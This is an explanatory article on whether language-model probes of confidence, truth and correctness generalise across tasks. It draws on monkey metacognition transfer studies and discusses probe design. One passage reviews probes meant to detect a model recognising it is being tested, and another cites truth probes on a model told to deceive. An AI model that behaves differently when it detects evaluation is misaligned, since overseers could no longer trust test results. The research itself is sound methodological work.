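# Testing whether a model's internal state signal generalises across tasks

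## What would make an internal signal a stable state?

A large language model computes long lists of numbers and turns them into a prediction of the next word. Researchers can record those numbers while the model runs, and much recent work searches them for signs of the model's condition, such as its confidence in an answer. An internal signal is any such sign, whether it comes from the recorded numbers or from a response the model has learned to give. A signal may work well on one set of questions for reasons that have little to do with the condition it is meant to indicate. Trying it on different tasks is the main way to check for this.

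*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) is a typical case. The researchers gave trivia questions to six openly available models and recorded each model's internal numbers after it had processed the question but before it began to answer. They found a pattern in these numbers that tended to score questions the model went on to answer correctly higher than those it got wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's small models, a randomly chosen question it answered correctly scored higher than a randomly chosen one it got wrong about 80% of the time. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", and those questions tended to score lowest. The researchers suggested that the pattern could be interpreted as the model's confidence.

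That may be correct, but it goes well beyond the result. On questions about birth years, one model's highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which is equally consistent with a signal of confidence and a signal of how famous the person is. The "I don't know" replies are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted them as wrong answers when they built the pattern. That choice partly explains their low scores, but not why they scored below the other wrong answers.

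### Activations, probes and directions

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes something from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds the result to the vector at that position. The vector at any layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. Researchers often take the activation at the last token, because only that position can draw on the whole text.

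It would be convenient if one of the 4,096 numbers stood for "sure". Single numbers, however, often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that weighs all of them together. A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that shifts the result up or down. The dot tells the reader to multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (0.5, 1, 2) and b = −0.3. The products are 1, −1 and 1, their sum is 1, and the score is 0.7.

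Geometrically, an activation is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and w is an arrow in that space that gives the probe's direction. Moving the point along the arrow raises the score, while moving it at right angles to the arrow changes nothing. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set w to the difference between the average activation for questions the model got right and the average for questions it got wrong. Their score is (h − μ)·w/‖w‖, where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. This is the formula above with w scaled to length one and b chosen so that the midpoint scores zero. Other researchers let an algorithm adjust w until the scores predict the labels as well as possible.

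A more flexible probe may compute the property itself from related information, or even find it in noise, in which case its success reveals little about the model. Barez and colleagues therefore advise using the simplest probe that works.

### Scoring a probe

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a probe that separates right answers from wrong ones, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than both wrong answers' scores, while the 0.4 is higher than the 0.2 but lower than the 0.6. Three of the four pairs are therefore in the correct order, so AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly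 but ranks them in the wrong order.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all four scores by ten leaves it at 0.75, although anyone who took the scores for probabilities would then think every answer almost certainly wrong. Calibration is a separate property that measures whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, give the example of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which was overconfident on multiple-choice questions even though its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.778.

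### Truth, correctness and uncertainty

Discussions of probes often conflate three properties that can vary separately. The first is the truth of a statement given to the model, such as "The city of Paris is in France", which doesn't depend on what the model does with it. The second is the correctness of the model's own answer, which depends on both the answer and the facts. The third is the model's uncertainty, which is a property of the model alone.

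Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, measured uncertainty on multiple-choice questions by entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to option i. A model that puts 0.97 on one option and 0.01 on each of the other three has an entropy of about 0.17. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the four has 1.39. The right answer appears nowhere in the formula, so a model with 0.97 on a wrong option counts as very certain. (Strictly, entropy measures how concentrated the answers are, which is only one way to understand uncertainty.)

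Patel and colleagues then asked whether uncertainty and error have the same internal basis. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few components out of many thousands, and switched off selected components in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing a single component that was more active under uncertainty could cut accuracy by about 10%. Of the components that were more active only when the model was wrong, 68% made almost no difference. This suggests that uncertainty and error are distinct inside the model as well as by definition, but the classification of components is sensitive to the cut-off between "confident" and "uncertain". With a looser cut-off, only 7.5% of the error components kept their classification.

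A probe can follow a property other than the one its training labels mark. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer questions about mathematics and films, then asked each model whether it believed its own answer. Belief and correctness usually agree, but Lu looked at cases where a model rejected its right answer or endorsed its wrong one. Directions built only from correctness labels in one subject and tested in the other ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones in all eight comparisons, so in these cases they were closer to the model's verdict than to correctness. Lu kept only confident verdicts, so the experiment does not estimate how common such conflicts are in ordinary use.

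### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim a probe can support is that a property is decodable on one task, meaning that some probe separates the cases better than chance. This is fairly easy to establish because the probe can use surface cues, which are features of wording, format or topic that happen to correlate with the label. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts, before a model writes any code, whether the code will pass its tests. The probe's AUROC is 0.881, while prompt length alone gives 0.657, presumably because length correlates with difficulty.

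A stronger claim is that the same signal, with the same w and the same b, works on other tasks. If researchers train a new probe for each dataset and every probe succeeds, they have shown decodability on each dataset, but the probes may have nothing in common. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) finds a separate direction for each model and dataset, and concludes that models learn several kinds of uncertainty instead of a unified one.

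The strongest claim is that the model uses the signal, so that changing the signal would change its behaviour. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observed that early work had largely taken this for granted. A probe can pick up information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, removed components from the activations of a model that was answering true-or-false questions under an instruction to deceive. Removing components that mattered to both a truth probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing components that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

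An experiment like this can show that a model uses a signal only on the task tested. The model could rely on one signal for trivia and a different one for arithmetic, so researchers still need to test whether the signal transfers.

### Held-out tests and transfer tests

In almost every probe study, researchers train the probe on some of the examples and test it on the rest. This held-out test can detect a probe that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on surface cues. The test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so cues that correlated with right answers in training still do in the test.

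Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probe with a classifier that used only the text of each question, with no access to the activations of the model under study. On held-out trivia for Llama 3.1 8B, the text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.852 and the probe 0.804. Because a method without access to the model's internals can score higher, a high held-out score alone cannot establish that the probe has found a state of the model.

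In a transfer test, researchers apply the signal to a different task without retraining or adjusting it. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues moved both methods from trivia to simple sums such as 5 plus 2, the text classifier fell to 0.528, close to guessing, while the probe scored 0.858. The activations evidently contained useful information that the text classifier lacked. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the probe scored only 0.534. Neither result was predictable from the trivia score.

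A held-out test can also favour a method that transfers less well. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, compared ordinary right-or-wrong probes with probes whose training data they had balanced so that cues such as answer length could not help. The ordinary probes did better on held-out trivia in two of three models, but worse in five of six transfer tests. The two kinds of probe used activations from different positions in the text, so the balancing may not account for the whole difference.

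In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same form. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they consistently ranked true statements below false ones. This reversal would occur if the probes detected whether the city is in the country, which matches the truth of the original statements but is the opposite of the truth for negated ones. Probes from the middle layers handled negation much better, but this difference was not visible in the held-out scores.

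A stable internal state is a condition of the model that the same signal tracks across tasks, formats and contexts. A held-out test keeps the task the same, so only a transfer test provides evidence about stability. One successful transfer between two similar tasks is weak evidence, so researchers often test the signal from each task on every other task and report the scores in a transfer matrix.

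### What "state" means here

A "state" is defined functionally here, by what causes it, what it does inside the model, and how widely it has that effect. Philosophers have taken a similar approach to belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that a belief-like representation should be accurate, coherent (rewording a sentence should not change the result), uniform across domains, and used by the model. They treat all four as matters of degree.

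Stability is also a matter of degree, and it would be odd to demand more of it from a model than from a person. Psychologists use the term metacognition for monitoring one's own knowledge or performance and acting on the result. Steyvers and Peters note that in humans, perception and memory may share some metacognitive processes, while others may be specific to one domain. For language models, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found only early evidence in their review *Metacognition in LLMs*, and it points to differences between domains. A signal that works across factual questions but fails on arithmetic might therefore track a real but narrow state.

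None of these tests settles whether the model feels anything, because a system could pass all of them without experiencing doubt, and failing them would not prove that it had no experience. The same limit applies to a model's reports about its own states and to experiments in which animals learn to decline hard trials.

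## How did animal researchers test whether an "uncertain" response meant uncertainty?

Psychologists who study animals faced this problem long before anyone trained a probe on a language model. An animal cannot say that it is unsure, so in the 1990s researchers began to offer an extra option, the uncertain response, that lets the animal decline a trial. Monkeys, rats and a dolphin all used it mostly on hard trials. This does not establish that they were responding to uncertainty, because hard trials also look different from easy ones and pay less. To find out, researchers moved the response to tasks on which the animals had never used it. (Others have since given language models similar opt-out tasks.)

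### The basic experiment

In *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, Brown (2015) trained monkeys to find a circle of a fixed size among four on a touchscreen, one in each corner. The target was always 100 pixels across, and the other three circles were identical to one another. On the easiest trials, they were 24 pixels larger or smaller than the target. On the hardest, all four circles were the same size, and the computer picked one more or less at random to count as correct. A correct choice earned two food pellets, and a wrong one led to a blank screen and a wait. On two-thirds of trials, the monkey could instead touch a thumbs-down symbol to skip the test and get one pellet. On the other third, it had to take the test.

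These rewards make declining worthwhile only when the monkey is likely to be wrong. If p is its chance of being right, taking the test earns 2p pellets on average, which is more than the guaranteed pellet when p is above 0.5. On the hardest trials a guess is right a quarter of the time and earns half a pellet on average. (The wait after an error makes guessing a little worse than that.)

Researchers usually check whether the animal declines more hard trials than easy ones, and whether it is more accurate on tests it chooses to take than on tests it is forced to take. Eight of Brown's 12 monkeys reached the training criterion, a 30% difference between how often they declined the hardest and the easiest trials. As a group, these eight were also more accurate on chosen tests. The other four never learned to use the option to decline properly, and Brown dropped them from the later experiments.

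By then each successful monkey had completed at least 20 sessions of 180 trials, or 3,600 trials, which gave it ample opportunity to learn a simpler rule than "decline when unsure". Within any one level of difficulty, the monkeys were no more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones, so their whole advantage came from skipping the hard levels. This fits a simpler rule rather well, because monitoring a doubt that varied from trial to trial should have helped them within a level too. Brown answers that trials at the same level may have differed too little for this to show.

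### Simpler explanations

Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, considered whether four classes of mechanism could explain results like these, and warned that an animal's success by the usual criteria does not show which mechanism produced it. Several of the possible mechanisms don't require the animal to monitor its own knowledge.

One alternative explanation is learned avoidance of particular displays. A monkey that has often seen four equal circles lead to a blank screen could simply touch the thumbs-down symbol whenever it sees them. It might also rely on less obvious cues, such as the overall brightness of the screen or the distance between the circles and the screen's edge.

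A more flexible explanation, based on reward history, is that the monkey keeps a rough estimate of what each action has earned in similar situations and picks the action with the highest estimate. It would then decline a test wherever tests have tended to earn less than one pellet, even if it has not memorised any of the displays.

The monkey could also use its hesitation as a cue. If it often wavers between two corners before making a mistake, it may learn that wavering predicts a blank screen. This is closer to monitoring uncertainty, since uncertainty presumably causes the wavering, but the monkey would be relying on its behaviour rather than on a sense of what it knows.

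Response competition can produce an "uncertain" response without any cue. An animal that knows the answer has a strong tendency to reach for it, which suppresses other actions. When that tendency is weak, the animal does something else, which may happen to be touching the decline symbol. Brown illustrates the idea with experiments in which an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes. Animals that saw the food go in reach for it at once, while those that did not tend to look into the tubes first. The second group may be seeking information, or they may look around only because they have no strong tendency to reach.

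### Public and private cues

Brown distinguishes these possibilities partly by who could use the cue. A public cue is one that a well-informed observer could use as well as the animal can, such as the display, the record of past rewards or the animal's visible hesitation. A private cue, such as the strength of a memory, is available only to the animal. Brown gives the example of a person whose friend asks for help spelling a word. The person might expect to succeed because they are the better speller, and the friend could predict this too. If the word is familiar but difficult, the person may have to try recalling the spelling first, and nobody else can observe how well that goes.

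A new task removes many public cues at once. A monkey can't use what it has learned about the sizes of circles to predict which squares will be hard to distinguish by brightness. If it had been relying on the look of the circles, its uncertain responses should no longer match difficulty until it learns again from rewards, whereas a monkey relying on uncertainty should decline the hard trials from the start. Researchers therefore give most weight to the first session of a new task.

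The look of the display plays the same role here as a surface cue does for a probe. Hesitation, however, is a public cue that the animal carries into every new task, and response competition can also occur in every task. Changing the task therefore does little to rule out either, so researchers also have to change the procedure, for instance by offering the choice before the test appears.

### Early transfer experiments

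Washburn, Smith and Shields (2006), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response*, added the response to two tasks that four monkeys already knew. The monkeys had to learn which of two objects earned a reward in one task, and match a picture to its mirror image in the other. Without further training, they were significantly less likely to use the uncertain response on trials where they might have known the answer. This is good evidence that they had not just learned to avoid the original displays. It is weaker evidence against an explanation based on reward history, because the monkeys had already succeeded and failed on both tasks. In the learning task, an observer could also tell when a pair was new and the animal could only guess.

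In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (2006, published in *Psychological Science* in 2007), Kornell, Son and Terrace asked monkeys to bet on answers they had already given. The monkeys learned to bet on perceptual tasks and then moved to a memory task, in which they saw six pictures one at a time, followed by nine pictures together, and had to touch the one that had appeared before. A high-risk bet won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong, while a low-risk bet always won one, so the high-risk bet was better only when the chance of being right was above two-thirds. On both the memory task and a new perceptual task, the monkeys made high-risk bets more often after right answers than after wrong ones from the start.

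The monkey placed its bet after answering, so the two responses could not compete. But it had also just experienced how quickly it answered, so it could have used its hesitation as a cue for how to bet.

Templer and Hampton (2012) instead changed the monkeys' memory while keeping the task the same. The experiments first appeared in Templer's thesis, *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (2009). Templer hid two raisins under one of four cups while a monkey watched, then blocked its view for a time. The monkey could choose a cup or slide a panel aside for a single raisin. The six monkeys were right on 80% of the tests they chose to take and 61% of those they were forced to take.

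Templer found a confound in this apparent evidence of memory monitoring. The monkeys were better at remembering raisins under the two front cups, and they declined more often when the raisins were under the back ones. When Templer analysed front and back cups separately, the difference between chosen and forced tests was no longer significant. The monkeys might have used the raisins' location alone to decide when to decline.

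Templer then ran three further tests. On some trials the experimenter hid nothing, so there was no location to remember, and the monkeys declined the memory test on 96% of these trials, compared with 31% of normal ones. This difference appeared in the first session, and two of the monkeys never took the memory test when nothing was hidden, so they could not have learned to decline it from doing badly. Templer next varied the delay, and the monkeys declined under 1% of memory tests after 3 seconds and 91% after 96 seconds.

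A monkey that declined whenever something unusual happened might have produced much of this pattern. So in the last test, Templer strengthened the monkeys' memory in an unfamiliar way, by lifting the cup a second time to show the raisins again. The monkeys declined 33% of these tests and 56% of normal ones. All six declined less often after the second look, although for two of them the drop was only 2 and 6 percentage points.

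The response evidently varied with the monkeys' memory, which a rule about odd trials cannot explain. Some public cues remained, because an observer who timed the delay could have predicted its effect. Response competition is also a serious possibility, since a monkey that has seen no food hidden has no reason to reach for one cup over another, and the panel was available at the same time as the cups.

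Failures can be equally hard to interpret. Orangutans in a similar experiment showed no sign of monitoring their memory, though apes had succeeded in the tube experiments. Templer points out that the orangutans chose between only two cups, with no delay, so the task may have been too easy for them to gain much by declining.

### Six experiments with one response

Brown's experiments, published by Brown, Templer and Hampton in 2017, are the most systematic attempt to remove public cues step by step. The same monkeys used the same decline symbol in a series of tasks, and for each new task Brown analysed only the first session in which the symbol appeared. The table gives p-values, where p is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant. Brown tested the group average, so the table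 shows how many monkeys took part, not how many would have passed individually.

| Task | Monkeys | Declining varied with difficulty | Declined hardest more than easiest | More accurate on chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Size (training) | 8 of 12 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.05 |
| 2. Brightness | 8 | p = 0.08 | p = 0.13 | p = 0.09 |
| 3. Arc length | 7 | p = 0.06 | p < 0.05 | p = 0.22 |
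| 4. Rotation | 7 | p < 0.05 | p < 0.05 | p < 0.05 |
| 5. Memory, option shown with the test | 7 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 | p = 0.06 |
| 6. Memory, option shown before the test | 6 | p < 0.01 | p = 0.06 | p = 0.12 |

The brightness task replaced circles with grey squares, which removed any cue tied to size. The monkeys declined 69% of the trials on which they had the option, up from 40% on the size task, and two of them declined every one. They might have been generally uncertain about the new situation, or they might not have known how to use the symbol there and so took the guaranteed pellet. Five of the eight declined more of the hardest trials than of the easiest. The relation between declining and difficulty was significant only when Brown excluded the two monkeys that always declined.

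Before each further transfer, the monkeys practised the previous task with the decline option until they used it selectively there too. One left the study at this point because it was too slow to complete its trials. The remaining seven did somewhat better when comparing the lengths of arcs, and better again when finding a pattern of dots with a particular rotation. The rotation task was the first new one on which the group met all three criteria, although one monkey still declined every trial.

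The four perceptual tasks, including rotation, shared a public cue. The hardest trials in each showed four identical shapes, so a monkey could have succeeded on all of them by declining whenever everything on the screen looked the same. The rotation result is therefore not decisive, even though the monkeys had already used the symbol with three other kinds of stimulus.

Experiment 5 removed this cue. The monkeys saw one of four clip-art pictures, waited between 0.2 and 48 seconds, and then had to pick it out from all four. Because the same pictures appeared in every test, the monkeys could not judge a test's difficulty by its appearance. The difficulty depended on how long they had to remember the picture. The monkeys declined many more tests after long delays than after short ones, and the effect was stronger than on any of the new perceptual tasks. The length of the delay was also a public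 cue, but it was irrelevant in the earlier tasks, so the monkeys could not have learned from those tasks to decline after long delays.

In Experiment 6 the monkeys had to choose whether to take or decline the memory test before it appeared. With no pictures on the screen, they had no answers to waver between, and no answer competed with the decline symbol. One monkey dropped out because it no longer did better than chance on the memory test. Among the other six, the rate of declining again varied with the delay, but the difference between the longest and shortest delays fell just short of significance. Brown describes the monkeys as "moderately successful".

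This last experiment is less conclusive than its design suggests. Between Experiments 5 and 6, the monkeys practised declining on the memory task until they clearly distinguished long delays from short ones. During that practice, they could have learned to decline after long delays, then done the same in Experiment 6 without consulting their memory. The step that excluded hesitation as a cue therefore made the delay a possible cue again. No single experiment in the series excludes every public cue, so the argument depends on how unlikely it is that the monkeys kept switching cues.

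Brown also has to explain why the monkeys did not transfer well at first if they had a general sense of uncertainty all along. Brown suggests that they first relied on the display because it was the more obvious cue. As the symbol appeared in more tasks, it was no longer tied to a single display, and uncertainty became the one thing the tasks had in common. This is plausible, but the monkeys were also getting more practice with the symbol, and Brown could not separate the two explanations.

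### The associative case and the replies

These experiments make it hard to believe that monkeys merely memorise displays. Critics have a stronger argument for associative explanations, which rely on learned links between situations, actions and rewards. They point out that an animal could decline exactly the right trials, on any number of tasks, by comparing expected rewards.

In 2009, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti described a model that produces both of the standard signs of metacognition, although nothing in it represents the animal's own uncertainty. Suppose a monkey has to classify tones as high or low. Its hearing is imprecise, so the same tone seems slightly higher on some trials than on others. With experience, it learns how often each answer is rewarded for each pitch it seems to hear. Near the boundary, either answer is rewarded only about half the time, whereas declining always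 earns the same reward, so the monkey declines. It will also be more accurate on the tests it chooses to take, because it skips the trials on which the tone seemed close to the boundary.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers had made a related argument in 2008, in terms of beliefs and desires. A monkey that only weakly believes the food is on the left will have only a weak urge to reach left, so it may choose the guaranteed reward instead. It can do this without also believing that its belief is weak. Since weak beliefs can occur in both perception and memory, Carruthers's account predicts transfer between the two.

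Brown's procedure leaves room for such explanations. The monkeys learned each new discrimination, including its impossible trials, before the decline symbol appeared. By the first transfer session they had already found out how little reward the hard trials gave, and they only needed to compare that with the one guaranteed pellet for declining.

In 2006, Smith and colleagues tried to rule out reward history as an explanation by withholding feedback until the end of a block of trials, so the monkeys could not tell directly which answers had earned rewards. One of their two monkeys still used the uncertain response adaptively. *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* describes a stricter test, which combined deferred and rearranged feedback with a series of quite different tasks. Both humans and monkeys still declined the most difficult trials.

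Le Pelley replied in 2012 that a simple reinforcement learning model could also reproduce this behaviour. Deferred feedback makes the link between a choice and its reward harder to detect but does not remove it. Suppose a block contains three easy trials, each earning 1.8 pellets on average, and one impossible trial. The monkey earns about 5.9 pellets in the block if it guesses on the impossible trial and 6.4 if it declines. A learner that credits the total to every choice it made in the block will, after enough blocks, come to prefer declining on impossible trials. This learning is slow, so it explains performance after long training better than success at the start of a new task.

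*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct evidence about hesitation. Four macaques chose between two pictures, then kept a hand on the screen to wait for a reward. The reward came after an unpredictable time, and only if the choice was right, so a monkey that doubted its answer did better to give up early. The monkeys waited longer after right answers than after wrong ones. They also tended to answer faster when they were right, so they could have used their own speed to decide how long to wait. However, Cai and colleagues found no correlation between answer speed and waiting time.

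The researchers then used a magnetic pulse to disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex in two of the monkeys, a tenth of a second after the pictures appeared. The monkeys chose as accurately as before, but their waiting no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It now correlated weakly with their speed (r = −0.195), which suggests that they had lost access to a better cue and were relying on a public one. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only two animals, but there would be no reason to expect the change if the monkeys had been relying on hesitation alone from the start.

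None of this refutes Carruthers's argument, which does not depend on which signal controls the response. If the same weak-belief signal makes a monkey decline to answer in brightness, rotation and memory tasks, that signal is a stable internal state in the functional sense. But Carruthers denies that the monkey represents the state as its own, and transfer experiments cannot settle whether it does.

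The distinction between introspection and the use of cues may also be too sharp. Ferrigno et al. (2019) found that confidence in both monkeys and people depends partly on how perceptually salient the stimuli are, which can mislead them. If relying on such cues ruled out metacognition in monkeys, much of human confidence wouldn't count as metacognition either.

### One ability or several?

A 2025 review, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, finds strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can monitor some of their memories. It is less clear how general the ability is. Hampton (2019) concludes that monkeys with a metacognitive skill in one domain generalise it "at least weakly" to others, and Brown's results fit that description.

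Cai and colleagues tested four macaques for 20 days each on perception and on memory. In the perceptual task, the monkeys judged which of two pictures had the higher or lower resolution. In the memory task, they watched a four-second video and chose which of two frames had come earlier. Waiting time predicted accuracy in both tasks, so the monkeys could express confidence the same way in each.

The researchers then compared the monkeys' metacognitive efficiency, meta-d′/d′. Here d′ measures how well a monkey tells the two options apart, and meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well its waiting separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The ratio corrects for confidence being easier to get right when the task is easy. A ratio of 1 means the waiting reflects all the information that went into the choice.

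Daily accuracy on the two tasks was correlated (r = 0.27), but daily efficiency was not (r = 0.11, p = 0.32). Efficiency scores were also more similar between monkeys on the same task than between tasks for the same monkey, but accuracy scores were not. Cai and colleagues conclude that metacognition in macaques is "highly domain-specific".

That claim seems too strong. Each correlation rests on 80 pairs of daily scores from only four animals, and with so little data a gap between 0.27 and 0.11 could easily arise by chance. A ratio of two noisy estimates is also noisy, which tends to hide any correlation. The researchers also calculated an index of how far each monkey's efficiency differed between the tasks. When they took account of which task had the higher score, only two of the four monkeys differed significantly from chance.

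The finding is compatible with successful transfer. A transfer experiment tests whether an animal can use one response appropriately on a new task, whereas the correlation measures whether the animal judges its memory well on the same days that it judges its perception well. A monkey might use a single general signal of uncertainty in both tasks and still be better at one, if the signal is based on better information there.

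## How should a transfer test be designed and scored?

Brown's monkeys could keep learning during each new task, which made their successes harder to interpret. Researchers can avoid this problem with a probe by applying it to the new task without further training. But they can choose among activations from dozens of layers and every position in the text, and if they try enough combinations on the new task, they will eventually find one that seems to transfer. A good design therefore settles most of these choices before anyone sees the results.

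### Stating the claim and listing the alternatives

A claim such as "the probe detects uncertainty" is too vague to test. A testable version names the model, the property and the tasks, for example, "In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on trivia will rank right answers above wrong ones on yes/no questions and on arithmetic, and will do so better than the model's output probabilities." This claim would be false if the probe failed on either kind of task, or if the output probabilities did just as well.

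The next step is to list the surface cues that could produce the same score. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) separates information about the question, which is the same for every model, from information about the model, such as whether it has the relevant knowledge. The question alone is often enough to predict errors. A model that is good at science and poor at history will make most of its mistakes on history, so a probe can score well by detecting the subject. Two-option questions are easier to guess than open ones, so a probe trained on both can score well by detecting the format.

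Faulty answer keys have a similar effect. Seo and colleagues give the example of a dataset that lists only "physics" as the field of Daniel Bernoulli, who was also a mathematician. Such a dataset marks some right answers as wrong, most often on questions with several correct answers, and a probe can then learn to recognise those kinds of question. Prompt length and the fame of the people in the question also belong on the list.

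### Choosing tasks that separate the signal from its cues

For each cue on the list, researchers need at least one test task in which the cue is absent or, better, predicts the wrong label. A misleading cue is better because a probe that relies on it should score below chance. If the cue is only absent, the probe should fall to chance, which can be hard to distinguish from a real signal that has weakened.

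*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applies this approach to probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually train such probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chatbot requests, but benchmark questions also look different, often with a fixed layout and lettered options. Devbunova therefore added two groups that a probe relying on format would misclassify. One contained conversational lines from a test dataset, and the other contained real user requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions.

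A probe trained in the usual way classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the ordinary requests. But it also classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, and none of the conversational test items. The probe had apparently learned to recognise the format. Length and tone are unlikely explanations, because Devbunova had matched the two original groups for length, and rewriting requests in a formal academic style had almost no effect.

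Rewriting can introduce new cues. The language model sometimes filled in an answer when it rewrote a request. With those answers left in, the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, it classified 94–95% as tests.

Devbunova then trained a probe on all four groups together, and it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. This is a held-out result rather than a transfer result, because the training data included examples from every group. Both groups of user requests also came from the same collection of chatbot conversations, so the second probe may have learned to recognise the kinds of things people ask chatbots.

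In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) combined misleading cues with text-only comparisons. They trained probes to predict whether a request to an AI system needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it calls for an action such as a booking. For comparison, they trained three classifiers on the text of the same 1,600 requests. Two used the frequencies of words and short strings of characters, and the third used E5, a model that turns a sentence into a vector representing its meaning.

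On the main test of 920 requests, the probes for four models got all three properties right 92.5–94.8% of the time. The text classifiers did so 83.3–86.0% of the time, so the wording alone was enough to classify most of the requests correctly. The researchers also had a language model write 220 requests with misleading wording. One request gives the number of cables listed in a report called "Current Stock", then asks for that number. The report's title suggests that the system has to check live inventory, although the answer is in the request. A second language model labelled each request without seeing the intended labels, and the researchers finalised the set before running any probe on it.

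On the misleading requests, the text classifiers fell to 35.9–38.6% and the probes to 58.2–62.3%. The probes' lead over the best text classifier grew from 7–9 percentage points to 20–24, which is good evidence that they were using something beyond the cues these classifiers could detect. However, the probes also lost 30 points or more, so either they rely partly on wording or the misleading requests are harder. The three properties also belong to the request and not to the model, so a better text classifier could in principle match the probes. Uncertainty is different because it can vary between models given the same question.

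### Ordering the shifts

It makes sense to start with small changes and then try larger ones, since a signal that fails on new topics is unlikely to be a general state. The table lists the changes in rough order of size for a probe trained on open trivia questions.

| What changes | Example | Explanation that success would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Other questions from the same trivia set | The probe memorised its training examples |
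| Topic | Train on history and film, test on biology | The probe recognises subjects the model is good at |
| Answer format | The same facts as yes/no or multiple-choice questions | The probe depends on the layout or on typical answer words |
| Kind of thinking | Arithmetic or code | The signal is specific to recalling facts |
| Way of responding | The model declines or places a bet instead of answering | The signal is tied to producing a particular answer |

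The order is only approximate because the size of each step can vary. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) put each topic entirely in either the training set or the test set, with models about equally accurate on both sets. The topics were whole subjects for the science questions but types of calculation, which are much more alike, for the arithmetic questions. The researchers therefore also measured how much each test question differed in meaning from the 100 most similar training questions, which is more informative than the label "new topic".

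Ideally, each step in a transfer test changes only one thing. Moving from open trivia to multiple-choice arithmetic changes the topic, the format and the kind of thinking at once, so a failure would not show which change mattered. Asking the same trivia questions in multiple-choice form isolates the format. But if the same question appears in training in one form and in the test in another, a probe might succeed by recognising the question. *Intention Collapse* (2026) guarded against this when moving probes between direct answers and step-by-step reasoning by keeping each question on the same side of the train/test split in both conditions.

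### What to fix in advance

The layer is the most important choice to fix before testing. Suppose a useless probe has an AUROC that varies randomly around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If a researcher tries it on 32 layers and reports the best score, that score will typically be about 0.54. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the inflation is smaller in practice. Bhandari and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the layer with the highest AUROC on a separate set of trivia questions, then using that layer on the other datasets.

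Choosing a layer by its held-out score is fair, but it can select a bad layer. Poulis and colleagues, for example, could not tell from held-out scores that their early-layer truth probes would reverse on negated statements. Researchers can instead choose the layer using a few development tasks and leave those tasks out of the results. Alternatively, they can report every layer and mark the one they chose in advance.

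If higher scores mean "more likely to be right" on the training task, they must also mean that on every test task. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a common measure that breaks this rule. It takes the absolute distance of the AUROC from 0.5 and keeps the largest value across layers. An AUROC of 0.2 then counts as much as one of 0.8, so a signal that usually ranks wrong answers above right ones looks like a success.

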